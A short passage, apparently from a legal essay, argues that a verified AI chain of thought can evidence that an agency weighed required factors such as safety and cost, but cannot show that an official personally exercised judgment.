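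A well-checked chain of thought could do much to meet an analysis requirement. Suppose a statute requires a transport agency to weigh safety, cost and the effect on small firms before it sets a standard for lorry brakes. The model's chain of thought covers all three, staff confirm the facts, and the recommendation changes when they double the cost figure and run the model again. The agency then has better evidence that cost affected the recommendation than a court usually gets about a human decision.

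A model's chain of thought would not meet a personal-judgment requirement. If the statute requires the Secretary to do the weighing, the chain of thought shows at most that the model did it. Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would only be excellent evidence of the model's weighing. The Secretary could use the text as a briefing, question how it balances safety against cost, and reach a conclusion. The Secretary's own thinking would then meet the requirement, but the model's chain of thought could not prove that this thinking took place.
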